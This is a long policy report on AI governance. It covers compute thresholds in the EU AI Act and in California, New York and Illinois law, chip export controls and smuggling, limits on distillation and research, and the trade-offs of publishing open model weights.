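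Juelich also co-wrote the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026. It considers how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It sets out two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that later events could prove wrong. Scenarios like these are useful for finding weak points before an attack, but they provide little evidence of how likely one is.

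### Which harms need the best model?

An attacker doesn't need the best model when a failed attempt does the attacker little harm and there are many targets to choose from. A fraudster who sends a million messages makes money even if almost everyone ignores them. A hacker looking for organizations that haven't repaired a known flaw can skip any that have. Keeping the newest model from the public offers little protection against these harms, because attackers can already do much of the work with older models that anyone can download. A better model would still let a hacker attack more targets with less supervision.

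Having the best model matters most when attacking a well-defended target. AISLE did not test whether small models can find an unknown flaw in software that experts have checked for decades and turn it into a working attack. Semgrep's results and the Kimi K3 test suggest that this is much harder than recognizing a flaw in a short piece of code. So an early lead is valuable to defenders of such software, even if it lasts only a few months.

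It is harder to judge how much these models could help someone cause harm with biology, because the work involves a long series of steps and a mistake in any of them can ruin it. If a person with a model's help gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, the whole series succeeds about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A modest improvement in accuracy could therefore make a model that is little use to a novice dangerous, but nobody has shown publicly how accurate it would have to be.

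## Where do rules based on training compute fail?

Laws that apply above a fixed amount of training compute cover the biggest new models but miss later models that reach the same ability with less compute. This has probably happened already. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 after a training run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the main laws start at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Lawmakers can change these thresholds or add other tests. The EU can already apply its stricter rules to a capable model below its threshold, but the American state laws don't include this power.

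### What happens above each line

The EU's AI Act is applied using two training-compute thresholds. Guidelines from July 2025 use 10^23 FLOP as a rough threshold for a general-purpose model, one that competently does a wide range of tasks. There can be exceptions on both sides of it (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk", though the developer can try to rebut this (European Commission, *Article 51*). Developers of such models must, among other duties, assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). The Commission can also place a model in this class because of its capabilities or impact, however little compute was used to train it.

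California's SB 53 covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other major changes, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025). Developers of these models must publish basic facts about each new one, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of their risk assessments for each new model, and report to the state every three months on risks from using their models internally.

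"Catastrophic" here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, which resembles the marginal-risk test. But under the law, a developer can't claim this exclusion by showing that another general-purpose AI model provides the same information.

New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. At $5 per chip-hour, that pays for about 10^24 FLOP on H100s. The 2026 amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the old text and defined a frontier model only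 by a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A distilled model now counts only if its own training exceeds that amount.

The loss is smaller than it looks because the old duties applied only to developers that had already trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models. The clause would have covered a large company's own small models, but not models that a small rival had distilled from the large company's model.

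Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed a similar law in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law adds a requirement that outsiders audit large developers every year.

| Law | Line (FLOP) | Extra test for the heavier duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Without undue delay | Already applies |
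| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | 15 days | Already applies |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | Enforcement from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

None of the three state laws makes a developer wait for a regulator to approve a model. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

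If passed, the federal FRONTIER Act would override the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to a summary by its sponsor cited in a forum post, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The bill also uses the 10^26 threshold, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes it as a framework with duties that depend on a developer's size. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

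### What a line is good for

SB 53 gives useful criteria for a good threshold. It requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result.

Training compute does well on the first two. A developer that plans to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens can calculate, months before anyone could test the model, that training will take 6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold. The thresholds also spare small developers. At $5 per chip-hour, and with H100s running at 30% of their top speed, 10^25 FLOP costs about $47 million and 10^26 about $470 million. Few universities or start-ups will spend that much on one run.

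Training compute is harder for outsiders to check. Ansari points out that the existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent way to verify them. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about 6 × 10^25 operations, which would be below the American threshold, while a rougher comparison with Grok 4 puts it close to 10^26. OpenAI knows how much compute it used, but outsiders can't tell from these estimates whether GPT-5 would count as a frontier model in California.

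In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that training compute is a good first filter because it roughly tracks capability and is cheap to measure early. They thought crossing a compute threshold should lead to closer scrutiny, such as notifying the government and testing the model, but should not be the only basis for choosing the model's safety measures.

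Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, was much more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), calling compute thresholds shortsighted. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes her reasons: the relationship between compute and risk changes over time, more compute does not always mean more risk, and a count of training compute leaves out improvements made when a model is in use.

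Developments since then give both sides some support. President Trump revoked the federal reporting rule in January 2025, but three states then adopted its threshold of 10^26 operations and used it mostly as Heim and Koessler recommended, to trigger reports and risk assessments. Hooker's warning about computation during use looks stronger now that the best models reason at length before they answer. Ansari finds that researchers increasingly accept thresholds as a first screen but also want capability tests and monitoring.

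The two positions are closer than they appear, because a first filter's mistakes are acceptable if somebody examines what it lets through. The main disagreement is therefore about how many dangerous models fall below the threshold and whether anything else would catch them. The American state laws contain very little that would. California only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models. Its legislature also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

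### How a fixed line loses an ability

Suppose training a model to have some ability takes just over 10^26 FLOP today, so all four laws would cover the first model that has it. If the compute required falls tenfold a year, another developer can reproduce the ability with about 10^25 FLOP after one year and 10^24 after two. The next table shows how long these reductions take at three of the published rates of progress, with costs at today's chip prices.

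| Compute required (FLOP) | Approximate cost | Years at 3x a year | Years at 10x | Years at 60x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $47 million | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10^24 | $4.7 million | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10^23 | $470,000 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

The American laws would miss the most efficient followers almost immediately, since any reduction in training compute puts them below 10^26 operations. The EU's presumption would miss them after about a year if the compute needed falls 10x a year, or after about two years if it falls 3x a year.

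The threshold would still have been useful, because the first developer would have had to assess the model, and governments could have learned from that assessment that similar models were on the way. That warning is most useful against attacks on well-defended networks, where a lead matters. It is less useful against help with a biological weapon, where a later developer's model can be just as harmful.

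### How the same line catches too much

A fixed threshold also covers more models as training budgets grow. The EU meant its systemic-risk class for the most advanced models, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that only a handful of companies were developing them. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer can now cross it with about a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

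Many of the extra models will be fairly harmless. A company might train a large model to make video advertisements or to answer customers in 30 languages. The company would then have to assess systemic risks that the model is unlikely to pose, unless it could rebut the presumption. Regulators would also have more reports to read, which could leave them less time for the models that pose serious risks.

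Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. The higher threshold would exempt many of these models, but also some of the efficient followers that the current one still covers.

A single compute threshold can't track both the largest training runs and a given ability, because the compute used in the largest runs is rising while the compute required for the ability is falling. If the first grows fourfold a year and the second falls tenfold, a threshold that starts at 10^26 would have to rise to 1.6 × 10^27 in two years to follow the largest runs, but drop to 10^24 to follow the ability, a 1,600-fold difference.

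The American laws are mostly meant to track the frontier. California's yearly review is supposed to keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The EU law is more open-ended. It requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and hardware as reasons, but it doesn't specify a formula or whether the thresholds should go up or down.

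### Why compute and ability come apart

Even at a single date, two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in capability. Mertens and colleagues found efficiency differences of more than 40x within one company, while the EU and American compute thresholds differ by 10x.

One reason rules based on training compute fail is distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. The student's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher, so a regulator who sees only the student's figure will underestimate what the student can do.

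Reusing an existing model causes a similar problem. The state laws count compute from the original training and from any later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but it is unclear whether a second company has to include compute that the first company used. If so, a hospital that slightly adapts a very large open-weight model could become a "frontier developer". If not, a company that makes important changes to such a model may have no duties under these laws. Both readings give odd results because the compute that produced an ability and the change that made it dangerous may come from different organizations.

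Models can also do better when they spend more compute on each answer. They may reason for longer, try a problem many times, or use software that gives them tools and memory. None of this changes the amount of compute counted as training. Under the thresholds that Ansari surveyed, including the EU's and the one in the revoked American order, using compute for inference triggers no duties.

Rules based on training compute also miss specialized scientific models. AlphaFold was trained with 100,000 times less compute than the EU threshold, and it would probably fall outside these laws anyway because they cover only general-purpose models. The revoked American order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A lower threshold for one field makes sense, but this one was still a thousand times too high to cover a model of AlphaFold's size.

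### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | What it catches | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the line | The few largest models | Little beyond a regular review | More of the efficient followers |
| Lowering the line | Cheaper copies of older frontier abilities | Paperwork for many harmless models and small developers | Distilled and specialized models far below the line |
| Capability tests | Able models of any size | Skilled testers, and uncertainty for developers until the model exists | Models nobody tests, and abilities the tests fail to bring out |
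| Rules for companies | A large developer's whole range of work, including internal use | Little to administer, though harmless work may come under the rules too | Small, new or foreign developers |
| Counting or monitoring inference | Misuse of models on commercial services | Constant screening and less privacy | Copies that people run on their own machines |

Changing the compute thresholds is the easiest fix to write into law. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, a Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but the section on updating them gives no power to lower them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithms and hardware. Those advances could make smaller models dangerous, and Congress would then apparently have to lower the thresholds itself.

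To keep covering the ability in the example for three years, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold to 10^23. The EU already uses that figure as a rough threshold for any general-purpose model, so it would no longer separate advanced models from ordinary ones.

Capability tests address the danger more directly than compute thresholds do. The EU can designate a model by its capabilities, and could do so for a model like Kimi K2.5, which was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Governments can also choose which models to test without a compute threshold. The American and British institutes tested DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models because they were prominent and performed well.

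Some tests are cheap enough to serve as a second filter. A full attempt at the British institute's simulated network attack cost about $1 to $85, although setting up the network and interpreting the results takes expert time. A good biology test is much harder to run, as the eight-week laboratory trial showed. A tester who makes little effort may also underestimate what a determined user could get out of the model.

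Timing is the other difficulty with capability tests. A developer cannot know before training how its model will score, and a government that tests an open-weight model after release cannot get the weights back. It is probably best to use both compute thresholds and capability tests. A threshold near the frontier gives early notice of the largest training runs, and an agency with the power to designate smaller models can look for those that approach a known dangerous ability. The EU has the legal basis for this, but the American states would need to add it.

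Company-based rules apply to developers based on their size. They suit risks that don't come from a single released model, such as poor security or the use of unreleased models inside the company. But existing American laws apply a company size test only to developers that have crossed the compute threshold, so the test narrows the laws' coverage. In California, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and has $400 million in revenue must publish basic information, but not its assessments of catastrophic risk.

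Revenue is also a poor guide to what a developer can build, because a laboratory can raise billions from investors before it has anything to sell. The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test. It would count a developer as "large" only if, over three years, the developer had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million in revenue. A well-funded laboratory without a product could therefore still avoid the heavier duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier draft would have exempted companies with less than $50 million in revenue from the basic duties too.

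A purely company-based law would cover a large developer's small models, including the distilled ones that New York no longer covers. It would do little about small developers that catch up by using efficient methods, and these are the developers that falling costs help most. It would also be hard to enforce against foreign companies, and many of the leading open-weight models come from China.

If rules counted inference compute as well as training compute, the totals would be misleading because they would mostly measure popularity. A 1,000-token answer from a model like Mistral Large 4 takes about 10^14 FLOP, so a trillion such answers take as much compute as a 10^26 FLOP training run. A popular homework helper could reach that total without harming anyone. A hacking attempt of 2.5 million tokens on the same model would use about 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP, a few billionths as much.

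Monitoring what people do with a model is more informative. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI at the point of use and found that the technology behind 15 of them is already in commercial use. This shows that providers have the tools, but not that the tools would withstand a determined opponent. The ratings draw on evidence from four vendors. A second person checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five.

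These methods work best when the provider cooperates and the user has limited skill, and Ansari rated none of them adequate against a state that runs its own systems. Checking customers is also harder for inference than for training, because a cloud company has only a few customers with very large training jobs but receives huge numbers of small, automated requests. To find the dangerous requests, it may have to inspect what people ask, which is much more intrusive than recording how many chips they rent. None of this monitoring covers open-weight models run on private machines.

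## Could limits on chips or research slow the spread?

Limits on chips can delay the next powerful model and reduce how many copies of an existing model someone can run, but they can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. They also do little to stop researchers from finding cheaper ways to train models, because much of that work needs only a few machines. Slowing that work would require limits on the research itself, which would seriously harm universities and open science.

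### What American chip controls restrict

The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 but has changed the rules several times. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. A month later, the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), buyers must screen remote users, and an outside laboratory must test every shipment.

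Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, but a rule that took effect in November 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides companies from China, or from other countries under a US arms embargo, with more computing power than about 760 H100s. Running at 30% of their top speed, that many chips would take about ten months to match the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model that scored close to GPT-5. If the compute needed for that ability falls tenfold in a year, the same chips could then train an equally capable model in about a month.

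Smuggling weakens the controls further. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, more than the power capacity of the largest known AI data center. Part of the evidence is that China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. Some of that gap doesn't reflect smuggling, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it ships them, and the figures include ordinary servers. But the servers that arrive through Indonesia and Malaysia average around $400,000 each, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Chinese companies can also legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

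AI Central describes the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress that proposed building tracking technology into chips. Tracking would help officials find smuggled chips, but they couldn't tell from a chip's location what it was computing.

### What chip controls can do once weights are public

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers publish a model's weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chip controls work poorly against one person running one copy of a model, but better against a state or large criminal group that wants to run thousands.

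Chip controls can also delay the next open-weight model. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable ones are Chinese. Slowing a few Chinese developers would therefore delay the models available for everyone else to download, including the developers in Africa who build on them.

The United States briefly had an export category for model weights. A January 2025 rule covered some closed models, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that it excluded any model whose weights were public. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally removed the category in November 2026.

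### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

Critics of export controls often cite DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, compares this with 30.8 million hours on H100s for the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek saved compute by using only part of the network at each step, doing some arithmetic at lower precision, and adopting a design that needs less memory. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but finds that their laboratories are adapting. Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI.

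Chip scarcity may explain only part of DeepSeek's efficiency. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced 17 of the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed only five of them. Even that share may be too high, since developers tend to cite their own work. Scarcity may have pushed DeepSeek to adopt other people's methods sooner, but American companies want efficient methods too, because they can then train a better model on the same chips. Nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips. Chip controls have probably delayed Chinese developers somewhat but haven't stopped them from matching closed models within about half a year.

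### How much compute new methods need

Chip controls would do more to slow the spread if they also kept researchers from discovering cheaper methods. To test whether they would, Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could now do that much computation in a day and a half.

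Barnett found that a limit of eight H100s would have excluded only about half of these innovations, as would a limit on total computation equal to the training of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Nine of the 36 took almost no computation because they were faster ways of getting the same mathematical result, although testing them properly can require many chips for a short time. Barnett concludes that only very tight caps would slow progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

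These figures leave out failed experiments, post-training, whatever closed developers have kept secret, and later tests at larger scale, which can take far more compute than the original work. But researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly. They might also focus on methods that take little compute to develop and use, in which case the cap would encourage the kind of progress that makes compute controls less effective.

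Caps may become more effective. The compute used in such experiments has grown about 2.5x a year. If that trend continues, developing a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s.

Josephson is more optimistic about hardware controls. His team tested several well-known improvements on a small language model. Three of them, which help at any scale, together reduced the compute needed by about 3.5x. The team estimated from past research that improvements that help mainly at large scale reduce compute by 10x to 50x or more, and account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. Josephson therefore expects export controls to slow progress without stopping it.

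The transformer's inventors needed only one machine, but the largest savings in computing power came years later, in much bigger training runs. Limits on chips probably do more to stop a group from proving that a method works at scale than from thinking of it. Followers in particular benefit from published research because they can read about methods others have already proved and don't have to repeat all the tests.

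### What it would take to restrain training

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) asks what governments would need if they later decided AI development had become too dangerous to continue unchecked. Barnett assumes a regime that would ban training runs above a compute threshold. Governments would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that undermines the threshold and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

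The plan focuses on training because a finished model runs on so few chips that its use is hard to control. Governments also couldn't rely on deleting a dangerous model later, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and no state can reliably prove to a rival that it has deleted them all.

Barnett identifies 15 developments that could take this option away and judges how easily governments could reverse each one:

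| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips or of new production | Ways to fool chip monitoring |
| Compute thresholds | Algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI and more compute per answer | Training across many sites; failure of research limits | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can run without human help | | |
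| Politics | | Dependence on AI; a less cooperative world | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Algorithmic progress belongs in the first column because a method is information, and nobody can take it back once it is published. Governments can respond by lowering the threshold and monitoring smaller clusters, but only up to a point. One H100 running for a year does nearly 10^22 FLOP. If the compute needed for an ability falls 3x a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would be within reach of that one chip in about eight years. At 10x a year it would take four years, and at 60x a little over two. Better methods for spreading a training run over many small sites would weaken the controls sooner.

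Barnett therefore thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. They could track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can do frontier AI research, so a secret government program might struggle to recruit them unnoticed. The approach would fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate, or if AI systems could do the research themselves.

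Deciding what to ban is the harder problem. Barnett would ideally restrict only research that raises general AI capabilities, but leaves the exact scope open. A method that makes training cheaper can help a university as much as a weapons program, so a ban broad enough to cover most of the relevant work would also stop much of ordinary machine-learning research.

### Stopping rivals from training on closed models

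Distillation is easier to restrict than research, because a closed model's owner can refuse to supply the outputs it requires. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extracted its models' abilities by systematically querying them.

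The US government has considered stronger measures. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP", which Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats as a trade argument more than a safety one. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for alleged distillation, and that industry campaigned against the idea. These restrictions would hurt American users of the models but would not remove any capabilities the models had already gained by training on another model's outputs.

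The government could instead treat access to a closed model as an export, as the Commerce Department did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether the possibility of distillation justifies this. Showing a foreigner a program's source code can count as an export, but handing over the version that a computer runs does not, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it.

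Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, gives a rough idea of how much time distillation saves. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 10x a year, the model reached that level about half a year sooner than better methods alone would have allowed, and distillation could account for some or all of the difference. If it falls 60x a year, better methods alone would have taken about seven months, so distillation would have saved little time, although the 60x rate may itself include some gains from distillation.

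Blocking distillation would probably lengthen the lag by months at most, because smaller developers could still use the best open-weight models as teachers. But a few months would give defenders useful time to repair flaws, and the measures have little effect on ordinary users as long as developers can tell those users from distillers.

### What the limits cost, and the case for paying

ABC News attributes the shortage of AI chips to demand that has outrun the supply of memory and manufacturing capacity. Export controls are not the main reason chips are scarce and expensive, but they do determine who has to wait. The November rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States. An American company can therefore build a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company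 can. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Supermicro have told customers in Southeast Asia that they can't ship servers already on order, and that banks have put related loans on hold.

A research cap would affect universities most. Barnett's earlier paper suggests that about half of past innovations would still have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, though that is a small cluster even for a university. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett proposes limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent chips from cloud companies. This would keep chips in a few places that governments can watch while still letting many people use them. But it would also make researchers more dependent on a few cloud companies, and it would work poorly for a hospital that can't send its records elsewhere.

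Limits on publishing also raise legal problems. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but still wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections. Research papers are a more familiar form of speech, so a ban on publishing efficient training methods would probably be harder to defend than limits on releasing weights.

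Surveillance would expand as the controls did. Barnett's proposals include chips that must constantly prove their location to work. Another option is for internet providers to look for traffic that suggests a hidden training run. In extreme cases, states might have to use military force against a violator.

Barnett replies that governments don't need to adopt the whole regime now. They could track chips, keep production concentrated, develop monitoring that distinguishes training from inference, and require developers to report dangerous capabilities. If AI turns out to be safer than Barnett fears, governments will have wasted some money and effort. If it doesn't, governments that waited may find there are too many untracked chips to recover, and nobody knows in advance when that point will come. The 2025 paper likewise argues that safer development is probably worth some loss of speed.

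This is a good argument for inexpensive steps such as keeping better records of where large numbers of chips are. It is weaker for limits on research, which do most of their harm immediately. But tracking chips becomes less useful if research continues freely. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by 10x a year, governments would have to track clusters a tenth as large each year to keep monitoring that ability. At 3x a year, they would have to make the same reduction about every two years. Tracking chips can therefore preserve the option of restraint for a few years, but preserving it for much longer would require the research limits that are hardest to justify today.

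## Should the weights of powerful models be published?

Publishing a model's weights adds little danger if people can already download an equally capable model, as they usually can. The decision is harder when the model would be the first downloadable one with a dangerous ability, because publishing it makes that ability available to everyone, including people a closed service would have turned away.

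### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, ban accounts or withdraw the model. CNAS (2024) says this is why closed developers spend so much on protecting their weights from theft. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on the risks of publishing weights, cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people who generate images of child sexual abuse favor open models because they run offline, out of reach of moderators.

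When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can host the model privately and adapt it, providers compete on price, and nobody can cut off the supply. Researchers can study the model's inner workings without asking permission, although Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) points out that the developer need not publish the training data, the full code or the training process. Outsiders may therefore find a dangerous ability without learning where it came from.

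Developers can't take back published weights, so delaying publication is worthwhile if tests might reveal something important. Suppose publication would bring users $10 million of benefit a month, and there is a 1% chance that the model has an unnoticed ability that would cause $10 billion of harm. Tests that catch half of such abilities would avoid an expected loss of 1% × 50% × $10 billion, or $50 million, which would justify a delay of up to five months. If 80% of the harm would happen anyway through other models, the tests would avoid only $10 million, which would justify a delay of up to one month. Nobody knows the real figures, and people who disagree about publishing often disagree about the chance of harm or about what other developers will do.

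### When to publish

Supporters of publishing by default stress how many people gain. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance says these models lower costs and bring other benefits across industries. The open letter published by Microsoft says America's AI leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem that reaches every sector, not on a single frontier model. Brookings calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest single potential threat to that leadership. This seems exaggerated, because the American lead also depends on chips and closed models, which such policies need not affect.

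Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, defends open weights against critics alarmed by the hacking capabilities of Claude Mythos. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Lambert says these critics wrongly treat the gap between open and closed models as fixed, and forget that a downloaded model also needs computing power and supporting software to be effective. The point about computing power and software is right for large campaigns but weak for a single attack, which can be very cheap to run.

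*Beyond the Binary* (2026) instead proposes tiers of release, with each model's openness based on a rigorous risk assessment rather than ideology or commercial pressure. Harmless models could then be fully open, and only dangerous ones would be restricted. The approach depends on tests that can show what a determined user would get from the model, and these tests are still poor in biology.

A developer could also publish the weights after a fixed delay. Mistral's three weeks of outside testing before it released Large 4 was a very short version of this. A delay gives defenders time to repair software, and users still get the model eventually. A delay is less useful in biology, where the danger doesn't fade.

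A stricter rule would permanently bar publishing the weights of any model above a certain level of danger. Meta appears to have withheld one model on these grounds, at least temporarily. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes an assessment that the model reached a "high risk" threshold before safeguards and "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". The argument for such a rule is strongest in biology, where a single misuse could be catastrophic. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer on biosecurity, calls open-weight models "unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good".

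The rules give different answers when one developer has already published a dangerous model and another is about to publish its equal:

| Rule | First open model with a dangerous ability | Second open model with the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| Publish by default | Publish | Publish |
| Publish unless tests show added risk | Hold back | Publish |
| Publish after a delay | Publish once defenders have had time | Publish, perhaps at once |
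| Never publish above a level of danger | Hold back | Hold back |

A test of added risk compares a model with those already available, so one reckless developer can lower the standard for everyone else. A ceiling on risk prevents that, but if only careful developers respect it, attackers download the reckless developer's model instead. Users then have one fewer supplier, with little added protection for the public. A ceiling therefore works only if nearly every capable developer respects it, in China as well as the United States.

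### If another country publishes anyway

One country's restraint delays an ability only until someone elsewhere publishes it. Open-weight models have recently lagged the best closed models by about half a year, so if OpenAI or Anthropic released the weights of its best model tomorrow, everyone would probably have its abilities about that much sooner. If a smaller American company published a model no better than the open-weight Kimi K3, attackers would gain almost nothing. "Others will do it anyway" is therefore a good argument for publishing only if the developer is behind the best open-weight models.

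Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so China's restraint would matter more than America's. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could stop its companies from publishing weights but has so far chosen not to. Open releases have won Chinese companies attention, investors and foreign users while they lack the chips to serve every customer themselves. The releases also undercut the prices of American rivals.

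Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this, because the government already watches the Chinese internet closely and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware. A cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to do so. If Webster is right, Beijing may restrain its developers once their models become good enough at hacking, whatever Washington does.

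### Paying for safer open models

Hedlin argues that the United States should compete in open-weight models and make them safer. He says a ban would leave the world market to Chinese models, and closed American models lack the low price and flexibility to win it back. He compares sharing new safeguards with China to America sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. He also thinks the American and Chinese governments could agree on common standards more easily if both countries had frontier open-weight models subject to them.

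Hedlin's main proposal is an advance market commitment. The government would set performance and safety criteria and pay developers only once they delivered models that met them, without taking shares in the companies. He thinks this would need tens of billions of dollars, partly because some open-weight developers struggle to raise money for a product they give away. He also proposes that federal agencies that need customized models prefer secure American open-weight ones, and that closed developers sell other American companies the right to distill their models.

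The proposal would help ordinary users more than it would hinder attackers. A school or a bank might well choose a safer American model, but a criminal can choose the least protected model available, and releasing a safer model doesn't remove the others. Selling distillation rights could even bring the abilities of closed models to open ones sooner. The money would be better spent if the safety criteria covered abilities as well as refusals, since users can remove refusals. Even then, a subsidy for safer models works only if developers know how to build safeguards that remain effective after the weights are published.

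### Does openness help defenders as much as attackers?

In cybersecurity, openness can help both attackers and defenders. The programmer antirez argues that limiting access would turn AI into a weapon. Volunteers who maintain open-source software can't find all of its flaws if they are outside the special access programs, while well-resourced attackers can get access to frontier models or train open-weight ones further. When a maintainer finds and repairs a flaw, the repair protects everyone who installs it.

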